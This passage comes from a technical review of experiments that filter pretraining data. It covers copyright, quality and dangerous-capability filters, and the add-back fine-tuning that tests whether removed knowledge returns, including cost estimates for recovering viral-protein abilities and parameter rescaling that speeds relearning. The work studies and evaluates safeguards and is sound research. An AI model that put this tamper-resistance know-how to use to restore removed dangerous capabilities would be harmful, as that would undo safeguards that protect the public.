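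More specific tests did find that the filtered model was weaker on facts from tables and lists, and on claims that people had altered to mislead a model. Filtering also reduced medical knowledge. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the blocked sites and trained it on 100 billion more, either with or without the blocked medical sites, such as WebMD. Including them raised its score on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a test of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. In a shorter version, with 90 billion tokens and then 10 billion, including the medical sites did not improve the PubMedQA score.

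Adding back blocked news sites, or maths and science sites, made no consistent difference. The researchers took the sites in these experiments from the 50 that lost the most documents. The medical sites contained about 10 billion tokens, the news sites 1 billion, and the maths and science sites 1.4 billion, so the last two groups may have had too little text to show an effect.

News, however, also seemed dispensable in a harsher test. The researchers removed 1,158 news publishers, another 4% of the tokens, from the already filtered corpus and trained a third model. Its average was 42.6, and it did no worse on questions about politics and events over time. One reason is that other sites republish news. In the unfiltered corpus, 0.354% of documents shared 50 consecutive words or word pieces with the New York Times website. After the filter removed the newspaper's site and the other blocked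 sites, 0.267% still did. The filtered model scored slightly lower on 1,000 multiple-choice questions written from New York Times articles, 27.5% against 28.9%, but both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the gap could be chance.

The loss may be larger where there are fewer copies of the removed text. The National Library of Norway, which has digitised almost all books in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers, helped train models with and without publishers' texts because the government wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the books and newspapers did 6.73% better on average over 28 Norwegian tasks than one trained without them.

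That figure mixes the effects of content and size. The larger corpus had 82 billion words and the smaller one 40 billion. Both models trained for the same number of steps, so training passed over the smaller corpus about three times and the larger one about twice. Copyrighted text made up only about 26 billion of the additional words. Much of the rest was text in other languages, which the researchers added to keep the balance between languages the same.

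De la Rosa and colleagues also trained the smaller model for another 10,000 steps on different parts of the copyrighted text. Newspapers raised its average score by 6.37% and nonfiction books by 3.22%, but fiction lowered it by 1.40%. The comparison model didn't get the extra 10,000 steps, so some of the gains could come from longer training. The model trained on fiction did produce the most varied text. The researchers say that judging fiction's value requires better tests of creative writing and plot understanding, so the 1.40% loss may reflect the choice of tasks as much as the books.

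When the researchers started from Mistral 7B, a model already trained mainly on English, adding the copyrighted text made very little difference. They suggest that Mistral had already been trained on so much data that more brought only small gains, or that its training data had included similar text. In either case, a copyright filter does less harm to a model that has learned from other sources, which would also fit the small effect of opt-outs on the English models.

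### Removing lines instead of documents

A quality filter often discards a good document because a few of its lines are bad. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) tried removing only those lines. They applied four sets of filters to the same web pages and trained a separate 530-million-parameter model on 10.6 billion tokens of each set's output. Because the amount of text was the same, differences in the models' scores come from the content and from noise.

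| Filters | Tokens left after removing duplicates | Average over nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| Web address and language only | 42.4 billion | 41.76 |
| The same, plus document rules and C4's word blocklist | 23.4 billion | 44.24 |
| The same, plus removal of bad lines | 21.0 billion | 44.68 |
| Blocklist dropped, more kinds of bad line removed | 27.2 billion | 45.45 |

The final version kept 16% more text than the version with only document filters and scored 1.2 points higher. The last step also dropped the blocklist, so it is hard to tell how much of these gains came from removing lines. Removing lines while keeping the blocklist raised the score by only 0.4 points and left less text. The final version still rejects any document that would lose more than 5% of its tokens in cleaning.

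The nine tests cover school science, common sense and general knowledge, but not long stories, dialect or abuse. The result therefore shows that a milder filter can keep more text without lowering the usual scores, but not that the model regains the abilities that document filters remove. The complete pipeline offers even less evidence that the model regains them, because its last stage favours documents that resemble the training questions of the same nine tests. Removing lines also can't help when the objection is to the whole document, as with opt-outs. If the unwanted part is smaller than a line, a developer can remove single tokens, as Rathi and Radford did.

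Some rules discard good documents that contain no bad lines. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a common rule that drops any page in which less than 80% of the characters are letters. The rule is meant to remove garbled text, but it also removes pages full of formulas. The researchers lowered the limit to 26%, relaxed two similar rules, dropped five others, and exempted pages that a classifier labelled as mathematics, science or code from all the rules. The revised rules kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion documents, while the usual versions would have kept 12.7 billion. A second filter, which scores writing, coherence, completeness and safety, reduced the total to 23.2 billion. Models with 3 billion parameters did 1.8% better on average when trained on the finished corpus than on its strongest rivals, though the researchers had also changed how they removed duplicates and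 sampled documents.

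## Filters built to remove a dangerous capability

Some newer filters are designed to make a model know less about a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons, without otherwise changing it. These filters are the best check on the ablation method because the experimenter knows one loss the comparison should find. A comparison that fails to detect this loss is unlikely to detect accidental ones. Toxicity and quality filters don't provide this check because their losses are unplanned, so an experimenter who finds no loss can't tell whether the model kept everything or the tests didn't cover what it lost.

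Experimenters sort their tests into a target domain, which the designers don't want the model to learn, and a retained domain, which covers everything the model should still do well. Papers usually call these the "forget" and "retain" domains, although a model trained on filtered data never read the removed text. Subjects near the border between the two are the hard cases, because a filter aimed at dangerous work with viruses may also remove ordinary virology.

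The check only works if the unfiltered model has the capability. Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to know anything dangerous, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the target domain and biology as the nearest subject they wanted to keep. Their smaller unfiltered models still scored too low on medical exam questions for a filter to make a visible difference, so they gave the exams only to their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. They also had to train on educational web pages, because a model of that size trained on ordinary web text knew too little medicine.

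### How large the intended loss was

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tried to remove knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They fine-tuned a small language model to recognise such content, scored every document in the corpus with it, and removed those that scored above a threshold. They then pretrained medium-sized models in pairs, one on the filtered corpus and one on the unfiltered corpus. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool so that both contained the same number of documents, which removes most of the effect of training on less text.

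Their test of the target domain was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. Guessing gives 25%. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. The researchers describe this as a 33% reduction, which they calculate from the part of each score that exceeds guessing:

relative score = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

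Filtering lowered the model's score from 33.7% to 30.8%. This drop of 2.9 percentage points is about 33% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The relative figure is the better estimate of how much knowledge disappeared, but it can make a small gap sound large when the unfiltered model is weak. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered model about 8%. The relative cut is also less certain than the raw scores. If the margins are standard errors, the drop is about five times its standard error, but the true relative cut could lie between roughly 22% and 44%.

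Multiple-choice scores can also reflect skills other than knowledge. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, reports that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. The researchers had trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50% on those questions, so much of its apparent knowledge could have come from such shortcuts. They therefore built two stricter tests. One keeps the 868 questions left after removing any that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

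Their filter was cruder than Anthropic's. A language model listed key terms from about 24,000 documents on the target subject, and the filter dropped any document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM's web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of instructional and specialised text. For that last stage, the researchers also tried a milder version, in which a classifier checked the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. This removed 4.96% of the documents instead of 9.36%. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so a little of the filtered models' training text was repeated.

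On the questions without visible options, the filtered models did no better than guessing. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the stricter multiple-choice test, but there filtering lowered scores less than circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on the target subject. The size of the measured loss therefore depended on the form of the question. Another experiment makes it more likely that the multiple-choice test measures something besides knowledge. The researchers mixed deliberately false biology into the last stage of training, expecting it to suppress the ability further, but the filtered models' scores often went up. False text shouldn't teach right answers, so they suspect that it made the models more familiar with biology in general, and thus better at guessing.

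Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering in terms of training compute. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text and recorded each model's loss on medical papers. For each filtered model, they then worked out how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. They tested document filtering, which removes whole documents, and a strict form of token filtering, which replaces each medical token with a special marker. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with document filtering did as badly on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. For token filtering, the fraction was one seven-thousandth.

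The 7,000-fold figure is probably an extrapolation. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size, and their largest model used nearly 900 times as much as their smallest. They would have to extend the trend below the smallest model they list to reach an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute than the largest. The gap between 30 and 7,000 is too wide for an extrapolation error to reverse the ranking, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

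The difference between the two filters looked much smaller on two sets of medical exam questions, because both kinds of filtered model scored close to guessing and a score can't fall much below that. Open questions showed the difference more clearly. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the models' answers to common health queries, and token filtering made correct answers at least ten times less common, while document filtering reduced them less. Some of the answers were fluent but false, including one that linked dry lips to cancer and heart disease.

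### A good classifier can make a poor filter

Before training anything, Chen, Tucker and colleagues compared several classifiers on labelled documents. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model prompted with a description of forbidden content, which had an F1 score of 0.96, against 0.94 for the small fine-tuned model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run over a whole corpus, so they tried it as a second step after the small model.

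Models trained on the combination's output did slightly better on the WMDP questions than models trained on unfiltered text, while the small classifier alone lowered the score. The researchers suggest that the labelled documents caused this, because language models had written them and real web pages differ from them in ways that matter. The researchers had read samples of the flagged text and found that it matched what they wanted to remove. Neither this check nor the classifier's score revealed the problem, which appeared only when they trained the models.

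Classifier scores are also a poor guide to choosing between document and token filtering. Rathi and Radford's document classifier had an F1 of 0.94 and their token classifier 0.89, yet token filtering removed far more medical ability for the same loss of biology ability. The scores come from different tasks, so they can't be compared directly. A document classifier can label every document correctly and still leave a paragraph of medicine in a page about something else.

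### What else went

In the Anthropic experiment, the retained domain consisted of prose, code, mathematics, the broad academic test MMLU, and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions as a separate group. At the threshold the researchers chose, none of the scores fell significantly. When they filtered too aggressively, the chemistry and biology scores fell most. The mathematics scores rose at some thresholds and fell at others, so that test was too noisy to show much.

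The reassurance about prose and code is weaker than it looks, because the researchers put these on a different scale. They measured perplexity and converted it as follows:

relative score = 2 − (perplexity with the filter / perplexity without it)

If the filter raised perplexity from 10 to 10.5, the relative score would be 0.95, which looks like a small loss. The formula for multiple-choice questions first subtracts the score for guessing, which makes any change in a weak model look larger. The plot therefore magnifies changes in the target domain but not in prose and code.

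*Deep Ignorance* tested its models on common sense, predicting the last word of a long passage, and 53 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, and found no overall loss outside biology. For harmless biology, it used the high-school and college questions but left out virology and medical genetics, which overlap too much with the target domain. That is reasonable for keeping the two domains apart, but it leaves a gap where an accidental loss is most likely. The filter drops pages because of words such as "pathogen", and by the paper's own account it was meant to remove too much rather than too little. Pages on food hygiene, animal disease or hospital infections could easily contain two listed terms. A model could have become much worse at questions that a nurse or a vet might ask, and none of these tests would have shown it.

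Rathi and Radford tested their token-filtered models on subjects close to the one they had filtered out. The models scored slightly lower than the unfiltered model on MMLU's biology questions, and about the same on other sciences and non-scientific subjects. The filtered models also followed ordinary instructions about as well as the unfiltered one.

The cleanest evidence on the retained domain comes from models of proteins instead of language. A protein is a chain of amino acids that can be written as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a study involving the UK AI Security Institute, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filter removed viral proteins. It needed no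 classifier because a public database records which organism each protein comes from, so the researchers could define the target domain far more precisely than anyone can with web pages. Every model trained for the same number of steps on the same number of tokens.

The researchers compared losses on 3,000 non-viral proteins held out of training. At every model size, the filter changed the loss by no more than 0.008 in either direction, less than 1% in perplexity. A non-significant difference can mean that the test was too weak, so they also ran an equivalence test, which showed that any change was smaller than 0.02. The filtered models did slightly better at predicting which distant parts of a non-viral protein chain touch, by 0.6 percentage points at 3 billion parameters. Each model was trained only once, so that gain could be noise between runs.

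Clear labels and the subject matter probably both explain much of this result. If models learn little about other proteins from viral ones, removing the viral ones does little damage elsewhere. Text is harder to separate because many documents cover both virology and other areas of medicine.

### Averages that hide where the loss fell

Maiwald and colleagues also tested whether the models could predict the effects of mutations. They compared the models' rankings of mutated proteins with laboratory measurements using rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. For viral proteins, the filter lowered the average correlation by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion. The drop was not significant at smaller sizes.

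The figure of 0.124 is an average over 31 sets of laboratory measurements, and very few of the sets have values close to it. The table breaks the average down by virus family. The last column and the row for the remaining families are calculated from the study's figures.

| Virus family | Sets of measurements | Change in rank correlation | Share of the total drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retroviruses | 6 | −0.342 | 53% |
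| Flaviviruses | 3 | −0.294 | 23% |
| Influenza's family | 9 | −0.018 | 4% |
| *Siphoviridae*, which infect bacteria | 5 | −0.010 | 1% |
| All others | 8 | −0.09 | 18% |
| All viral proteins | 31 | −0.124 | 100% |

Retroviruses account for more than half of the drop, though they make up only a fifth of the measurements. Without them, the average drop would be about 0.07 instead of 0.124. They are also the only family for which the researchers are confident that the filter did any damage, because the flavivirus figure rests on three sets and its confidence interval just includes zero. Retroviruses account for an even larger share of the damage to the prediction of hidden letters, about 77.5% among the families with enough test proteins to judge.

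Part of the reason is that the unfiltered model was much better at retroviruses than at any other family, so its performance on them had the most room to fall. Across families, the filter tended to reduce performance most on those the unfiltered model predicted best. The near-zero change for influenza's family could therefore mean that the filtered model learned enough from other proteins to do without influenza data, or that the unfiltered model was never much good at that family. To tell which, the experimenter has to look at the unfiltered model's own score as well as the difference between the two models.

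Most of the damage to letter prediction was on human-infecting viruses outside the researchers' list of pathogens of concern, a group in which retroviruses dominate. A developer who read only the average would wrongly conclude that the filter had weakened the model across viruses in general. At 650 million parameters, removing only the human-infecting viruses, 0.11% of the corpus, raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102. Removing all viruses and their close relatives, 4.8% of the corpus, raised it by 0.161. The broader filter discarded over 40 times as much text but did only about 1.6 times as much damage to the target domain, at least by this measure.

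### Refusing questions about a missing subject

Developers usually want a model to refuse dangerous questions as well as lack the answers. Filtering might make refusal harder, since earlier work on toxicity found that models trained on less abusive text were worse at recognising abuse. Rathi and Radford checked this on their largest models. They fine-tuned each one to decline health questions in a single sentence and answer ordinary requests normally, then tested it on new examples of both.

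The finding that filtering helps a model learn to refuse applies to removing tokens, not to filters in general. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests notably more often. A variant that left the medical tokens visible in the text, but never trained the model to predict them, refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

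Rathi and Radford think the successful model had an easier task than it seems. It could identify medical questions without understanding them, by detecting words that the filter had made rare in its training data. Hate speech offers no such signal because it consists mostly of ordinary words that appear elsewhere in the training data.

They checked this explanation with small classifiers trained on the models' internal representations. Separating medical from non-medical tokens was almost as easy in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, especially at larger sizes, but separating neurology from infectious disease was harder. The filtered models' representations still distinguished unfamiliar subjects from familiar ones, but were worse at distinguishing unfamiliar subjects from each other. This loss was also accidental, and the exams would not have revealed it. A developer who wanted the model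 to refuse questions about one part of medicine and attempt the others could not rely on this kind of filter.

### Abilities that other training supplies

*Deep Ignorance* showed that a filter can remove facts without removing the skill of using them. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models lacked the facts but answered well when given the abstract, because they had learned from ordinary text how to read a passage on the subject and use it.

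Some of the protein results fit the same pattern. Filtering out viral data hurt predictions of a mutated viral protein's stability less than it hurt predictions of how well the protein functions. Stability depends on rules that all proteins share, so a model can learn much of it from non-viral proteins.

Computer hacking is harder to filter out, because most of what it requires is also ordinary programming. On 24 October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, whose parameters (weights) anyone can download. The company removed security-related data before release because, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), it did not want a freely available model to push the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks. The weights are now public, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model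 weights* (2026).

Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during post-training. The company traced this to security content scattered through its general training data and to security tasks among its practice exercises. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding material. Moonshot then ran the comparison that this kind of filter calls for, using an internal test that gives the model three attempts at each task to write a working exploit for a recently disclosed flaw.

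| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, without it | 81.0% |

The new model gained 47.7 points over its predecessor without the security data and would have gained 57.2 with it. Removing the data therefore lowered the score by 9.5 points, and about five sixths of the 57.2-point gain came from something else. General coding skill is the obvious candidate. Writing an exploit involves reading unfamiliar code, finding out why a program misbehaves, and trying again after a failure, and a company that wants a good coding model trains these skills on purpose. Filtering them out would also make the model worse at coding, which is its main selling point.

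But the comparison can't show that coding skill made up the whole difference. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so it also inherited whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining, which the filter didn't cover. Some security content may also have slipped past the filter. An ablation that removed security text from pretraining too would show how much each of these contributed, but it would be extremely expensive for a model this size.

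The 9.5-point difference is uncertain. All three percentages exactly match a 21-task test with 7, 19 and 17 tasks solved. If the test was that small, the filter's measured effect is two tasks, which chance could easily produce. With 42 tasks it would be four. The jump from K3 is too large to be chance, but removing the data may have done almost nothing. Outside testing confirms that K3 was a modest starting point. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart had it attack a simulated corporate network, and NIST, the US standards agency, reports that it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5.

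Moonshot's coding scores don't show how much the filter reduced performance in the retained domain either. The released model scored 61.2% on the company's own test of long programming tasks, up from 55.95% for K3, but K3 is older and had less training. The right comparison is with a version of the released model trained with the security data included. The filtered model could score a point or two below that version and still show a five-point gain over K3.

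## Training on the discarded text to see what returns

A model may score low after filtering because it never learned the subject, because it is unfamiliar with the test format, or because it knows the answers but doesn't give them when asked in an ordinary way. Add-back training, which means training the model on the discarded text or similar text, can help tell these cases apart. The experimenter plots the model's score against the amount of extra training, and this relearning curve should have a different shape in each case.

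### What each explanation predicts

| Reason for the low score | Extra training on test-style questions about other subjects | Extra training on unrelated ordinary text | Extra training on the missing subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The knowledge is missing | Little change | Little change | Slow rise, mostly on facts that the text contains |
| The test format is unfamiliar | Early jump, then flat | Little change | Rise only if the text resembles the test |
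| The model doesn't show what it knows | Possible jump | Possible jump | Early jump, even on facts that the text doesn't mention |

The clearest examples of hidden knowledge come from unlearning, which trains a finished model to suppress something it has learned. *Deep Ignorance* compared filtered models with models that had undergone circuit breaking, a kind of unlearning, by training both on ordinary Wikipedia text. The circuit-broken models soon regained their knowledge of biological threats, although the text was not about biology, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. This is good evidence that the filtered models were not hiding the knowledge.

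Suppressed knowledge seems to return faster when it is still more accessible inside the unlearned model. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) reports a measure of this accessibility. The higher it was before any further training, the fewer steps the model needed to recover (a rank correlation of −0.70). But the measure could not predict which particular facts would come back.

The choice of add-back text also affects the recovery curve. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), unlearned models recovered more from text with a sentence structure similar to the suppressed text's than from text on the same topic. A model may therefore recover quickly only because the add-back text is worded like the test.

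### Checking the test format

A filter that removes pages about a subject also removes quizzes and exam questions about it, so the filtered model may have had less practice with that kind of test. To check this, *Deep Ignorance* trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on almost 100,000 multiple-choice documents taken from MMLU's training questions. It first ran its keyword filter over these documents to keep the target subject out.

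On the stricter multiple-choice test, the unfiltered model's score rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered model's from 33.9% to 35.8%, so the gap barely changed, from 9.7 points to 9.8. If unfamiliarity with the format had caused the gap, the filtered model should have gained more. The training did change the models in other ways, as both improved by 8 to 10 points at predicting the last word of a passage. The researchers think both models had already learned the format well, because the last stage of their original training included 8.4 billion tokens of instruction examples, many of them multiple-choice questions.

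### How much came back

The same team then trained the filtered models on about 24,000 documents on the target subject, in two passes totalling 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this training to the end, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Maiwald and colleagues, discussing the same result, estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computing and describe it as enough to reverse the filter, which goes further than the original report.

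In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on 1,172 of the WMDP biology questions and tested them on 100 others. The unfiltered model answered 60.0% correctly and the filtered model 45.3%, so the filtered model was still about 15 points behind after this training.

Neither experiment came close to replacing the discarded text. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the models' original training data, and probably less than 1% of what the filter had removed. The lag therefore shows only that a small sample of text on the subject didn't supply the knowledge, not that the knowledge is hard to teach.

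Measured by loss on medical papers, recovery looks almost instant. In *DETER*, models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters were trained without the most medical fifth of their corpus. They then needed only 100,000 to 130,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as unfiltered models did. The filter had removed about 4 billion tokens from the largest model's corpus, and so little text can't have taught the model all the medicine it had missed. More likely it learned how medical papers are written, which lowers the loss on other medical papers. The unfiltered models were trained on web pages about medicine and got no extra training on papers, so matching their loss is weak evidence that the knowledge returned.

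Maiwald and colleagues report the most complete recovery results, from protein models. They trained the filtered models on the viral proteins that the filter had removed and counted an ability as recovered when the filtered model did as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. They scored the models only at intervals, so the table gives recovery costs as ranges. It covers models trained without viral proteins or their close relatives. The researchers' dollar estimate for the largest model assumes $4 per hour for one Nvidia H100 processor, and the figures for the smaller models use the same price.

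| Parameters | Predicting hidden letters in proteins of bacterial and unclassified viruses | Predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $24 |

Part of the increase comes from larger models needing more computing per token. The 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much per token as the 650-million-parameter one and took 3 to 6 times as much in total to recover letter prediction, so it may have needed no more text. Between 150 million and 650 million parameters, the total rose about tenfold or more, so the amount of text needed probably did increase. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover from less text. Those models did improve faster with each step, but the filter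 had also put them further behind.

Recovery was nearly complete. After the full add-back training, the model's rank correlation with some sets of laboratory measurements still differed from the unfiltered model's by up to 0.136. At 650 million parameters, the training also raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026. This is more than the change the filter had caused (at most 0.008), but much less than the gap of 0.36 to 0.44 that the training closed on viral proteins.

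The size of a loss didn't always predict how much training it took to reverse. The filter did the most damage on one group of viruses, yet the 650-million-parameter model had caught up on that group by the first check. The group consists mostly of retroviruses, whose proteins may be similar enough that the model can learn most of what it needs from a few examples.

### Why recovery needs an unfiltered twin

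A recovery figure compares the filtered model's gain with the gap that the filter opened:

share recovered = (score after extra training − score before) / (unfiltered score − score before)

Measuring how much a filtered model recovers requires an unfiltered model trained in the same way on the full corpus. Suppose the filtered model scores 30 before the extra training and 40 after it. If the unfiltered model scores 42, the filtered one has recovered 83% of the loss. If the unfiltered model scores 70, the filtered one has recovered only 25%. If the unfiltered model also scores 30, the filter removed nothing the test can detect, and the filtered model has learned something new.

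Research on Evo 2, a model that learns to predict DNA sequences, has this difficulty. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, trained the model further on the excluded genomes and found that some of the unwanted abilities improved. But nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2, so nobody knows whether the model regained part of what the filter had removed, all of it, or more. Maiwald and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Evo 2 study, give this as a reason for training their own unfiltered models.

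Models trained on filtered data may still have some of the ability the filter was meant to remove. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that excluded knowledge sometimes returned rapidly in genome models, for instance when they had to generalise between species of the same genus. It also reports that simple classifiers trained on a model's representations could already pick up signals relevant to misuse. An add-back experiment on such a model would partly measure how easily training brings out ability the model already has.

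The unfiltered twin should get the same extra training, because that training may help any model. Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its average rank correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which still led by 0.091. The original gap was about 0.116, so when both models had the training, it closed only about a fifth of the gap. Most of the filtered model's gain was a general improvement at predicting the effects of mutations.

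### Whether relearning speed measures missing knowledge

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues challenged the whole idea of reading missing knowledge from a relearning curve. Their main point is that the same model can be written in many ways, and some of them learn faster than others. Take a model that multiplies its input by two parameters, *a* and *b*. Only the product *ab* affects its behaviour, but training adjusts the two parameters separately. For a small update,

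change in *ab* ≈ −η × *g* × (*a*² + *b*²)

where η is the learning rate and *g* is the slope of the loss with respect to *ab*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, the bracket equals 2. With *a* = 4 and *b* = 1/4, the product is still 1 and the model behaves in exactly the same way, but the bracket is about 16, so the model learns about eight times as fast.

Language models contain many pairs of parameters like this. Rosati and colleagues rescaled such pairs in the *Deep Ignorance* models, without changing any model's answers, and then trained the models on the WMDP questions. They trained each version three times, with the questions in a different order each time. The figures after ± are standard deviations across the three runs.

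| Model | Median updates before it first answered 60% of the training questions correctly | Accuracy on 100 new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 60.0 ± 2.2% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 42.7 ± 5.4% |
| Filtered | 150 | 45.3 ± 4.1% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 54.0 ± 5.0% |

The rescaled unfiltered model learned more slowly than the filtered one, although it had been trained on all the text that the filter removed. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may do little or nothing to slow relearning once this effect is taken into account.

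A fast recovery can also be misleading. For example, a tiny model that has no information about its task can learn it perfectly in one update if its input already contains the feature it needs. Two models that have read the same text can also relearn at different speeds. In one experiment, a 160-million-parameter model trained on a fixed amount of target text tended to relearn the task sooner if that text had come late in training.

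The objection holds against speed as a measure, but the evidence that the filter achieved little is weaker. The difference between 42.7% and 45.3% is less than three questions out of 100, well within the variation between runs. The rescaled model's low score may also reflect damage from the training rather than slow relearning. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the unfiltered model answered 52.8% of the full set of WMDP biology questions correctly before any of this training, and rescaling doesn't change its answers. If the 100 questions are typical, the training made the rescaled model worse. The number of updates needed to reach 60% is better evidence for the objection.

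Rescaling can't explain the initial gap either. The filtered model began at 39.9% on the full set, 13 points below the unfiltered one, and that difference doesn't depend on how either model learns. After rescaling, the filtered model was still 6 points behind the ordinary unfiltered one on the new questions, though this gap could be partly chance. Rosati and colleagues sped up only the filtered model, whereas a fair comparison would look for the fastest version of each.

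No one seems to have published a reply, but some earlier work includes a partial remedy, which is to tune the learning rate separately for each model. Rathi and Radford, who found filtering ten times as resistant to relearning as a leading unlearning method, did this, and so did *DETER*. Rosati and colleagues show that one kind of rescaling has exactly the same effect as changing the learning rate, so tuning the rate cancels it. Other kinds are harder to cancel. When they kept the best of three learning rates for a small unlearned language model, rescaling still cut the recovery time from 280 updates to 25, though they ran this comparison only once.

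Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can still be useful, but they object to treating the removal of information as a guarantee of slow relearning. A measured recovery cost is therefore best read as an upper limit, since another method might need less. The finding that the protein models recovered for under $80 is unaffected, but this weakens any claim that a model lacks knowledge because it relearns slowly.

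### Toxicity and quality filters

Add-back experiments have mostly studied dangerous knowledge. Some researchers have trained models further on text that a source filter removed, as Fan and colleagues did with blocked medical sites, but they compared results at one or two amounts of training and did not plot a curve. Welbl, Longpre, Li, Maini and their colleagues trained models with different amounts of toxic text, but none took a model trained on filtered text and trained it further on the toxic documents that had been removed. Longpre and colleagues didn't do this for their quality filters either.

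The closest experiment is in *Deep Ignorance*, which used two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models, one of them trained without toxic and harmful text. It trained both on 3,900 harmful requests with answers and tested whether they would comply with 250 new ones. The filtered model resisted only slightly better than the unfiltered one. But the training examples were not the discarded text, and the test measured willingness to comply, so the result doesn't show whether training on the discarded text would restore the ability to recognize toxicity.

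The model trained with the strictest toxicity filter scored lower on Longpre and colleagues' recognition tests, but probably not because the test was unfamiliar, since fine-tuning had given every model plenty of practice with the format. If the ability was only hidden, that fine-tuning did not bring it out. Training both this model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one on the discarded documents would show whether ordinary text could restore the ability.

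## How model size and compute change the result

Most of the ablations described so far used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, because the researchers had to train several models. Commercial models are much larger, so a developer who runs an ablation on a small model needs to know whether a large model would show the same loss. Small-model results usually hold for large models when the ablation compares whole corpora on a broad benchmark. They are much less reliable for one narrow ability, because a small model may not learn that ability even from unfiltered text, and the ablation then shows no loss.

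### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri and colleagues asked how good a model each corpus could produce if computing power were no limit. They measured the value of a corpus *D* by the lowest loss that any model reaches after training on it:

best loss(*D*) = minimum over *M* and *N* of loss(*D*, *M*, *N*)

Here *M* is the number of parameters and *N* the number of training steps. By this standard, a filter is worth using only if it lowers the minimum loss. To estimate this minimum, the researchers trained models of several sizes, from 15 million to 7 billion parameters. For each size, they doubled the training duration from one run to the next until the loss levelled off or they ran out of computing power.

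They could not do this for all of Common Crawl, so they used the 670-million-token sample and the five filters from the table in the first section. The filters left between 2.1% and 50.4% of the sample. The filtered corpora have roughly the same relative sizes as they would at full scale.

With little compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst models. At 15 million parameters, it seemed unlikely ever to catch up with four of the five filtered corpora, even after 100 billion tokens of training (about 150 passes over the sample). At 330 million parameters and above, it beat all five filtered corpora given enough training, and it overtook them earlier in larger models.

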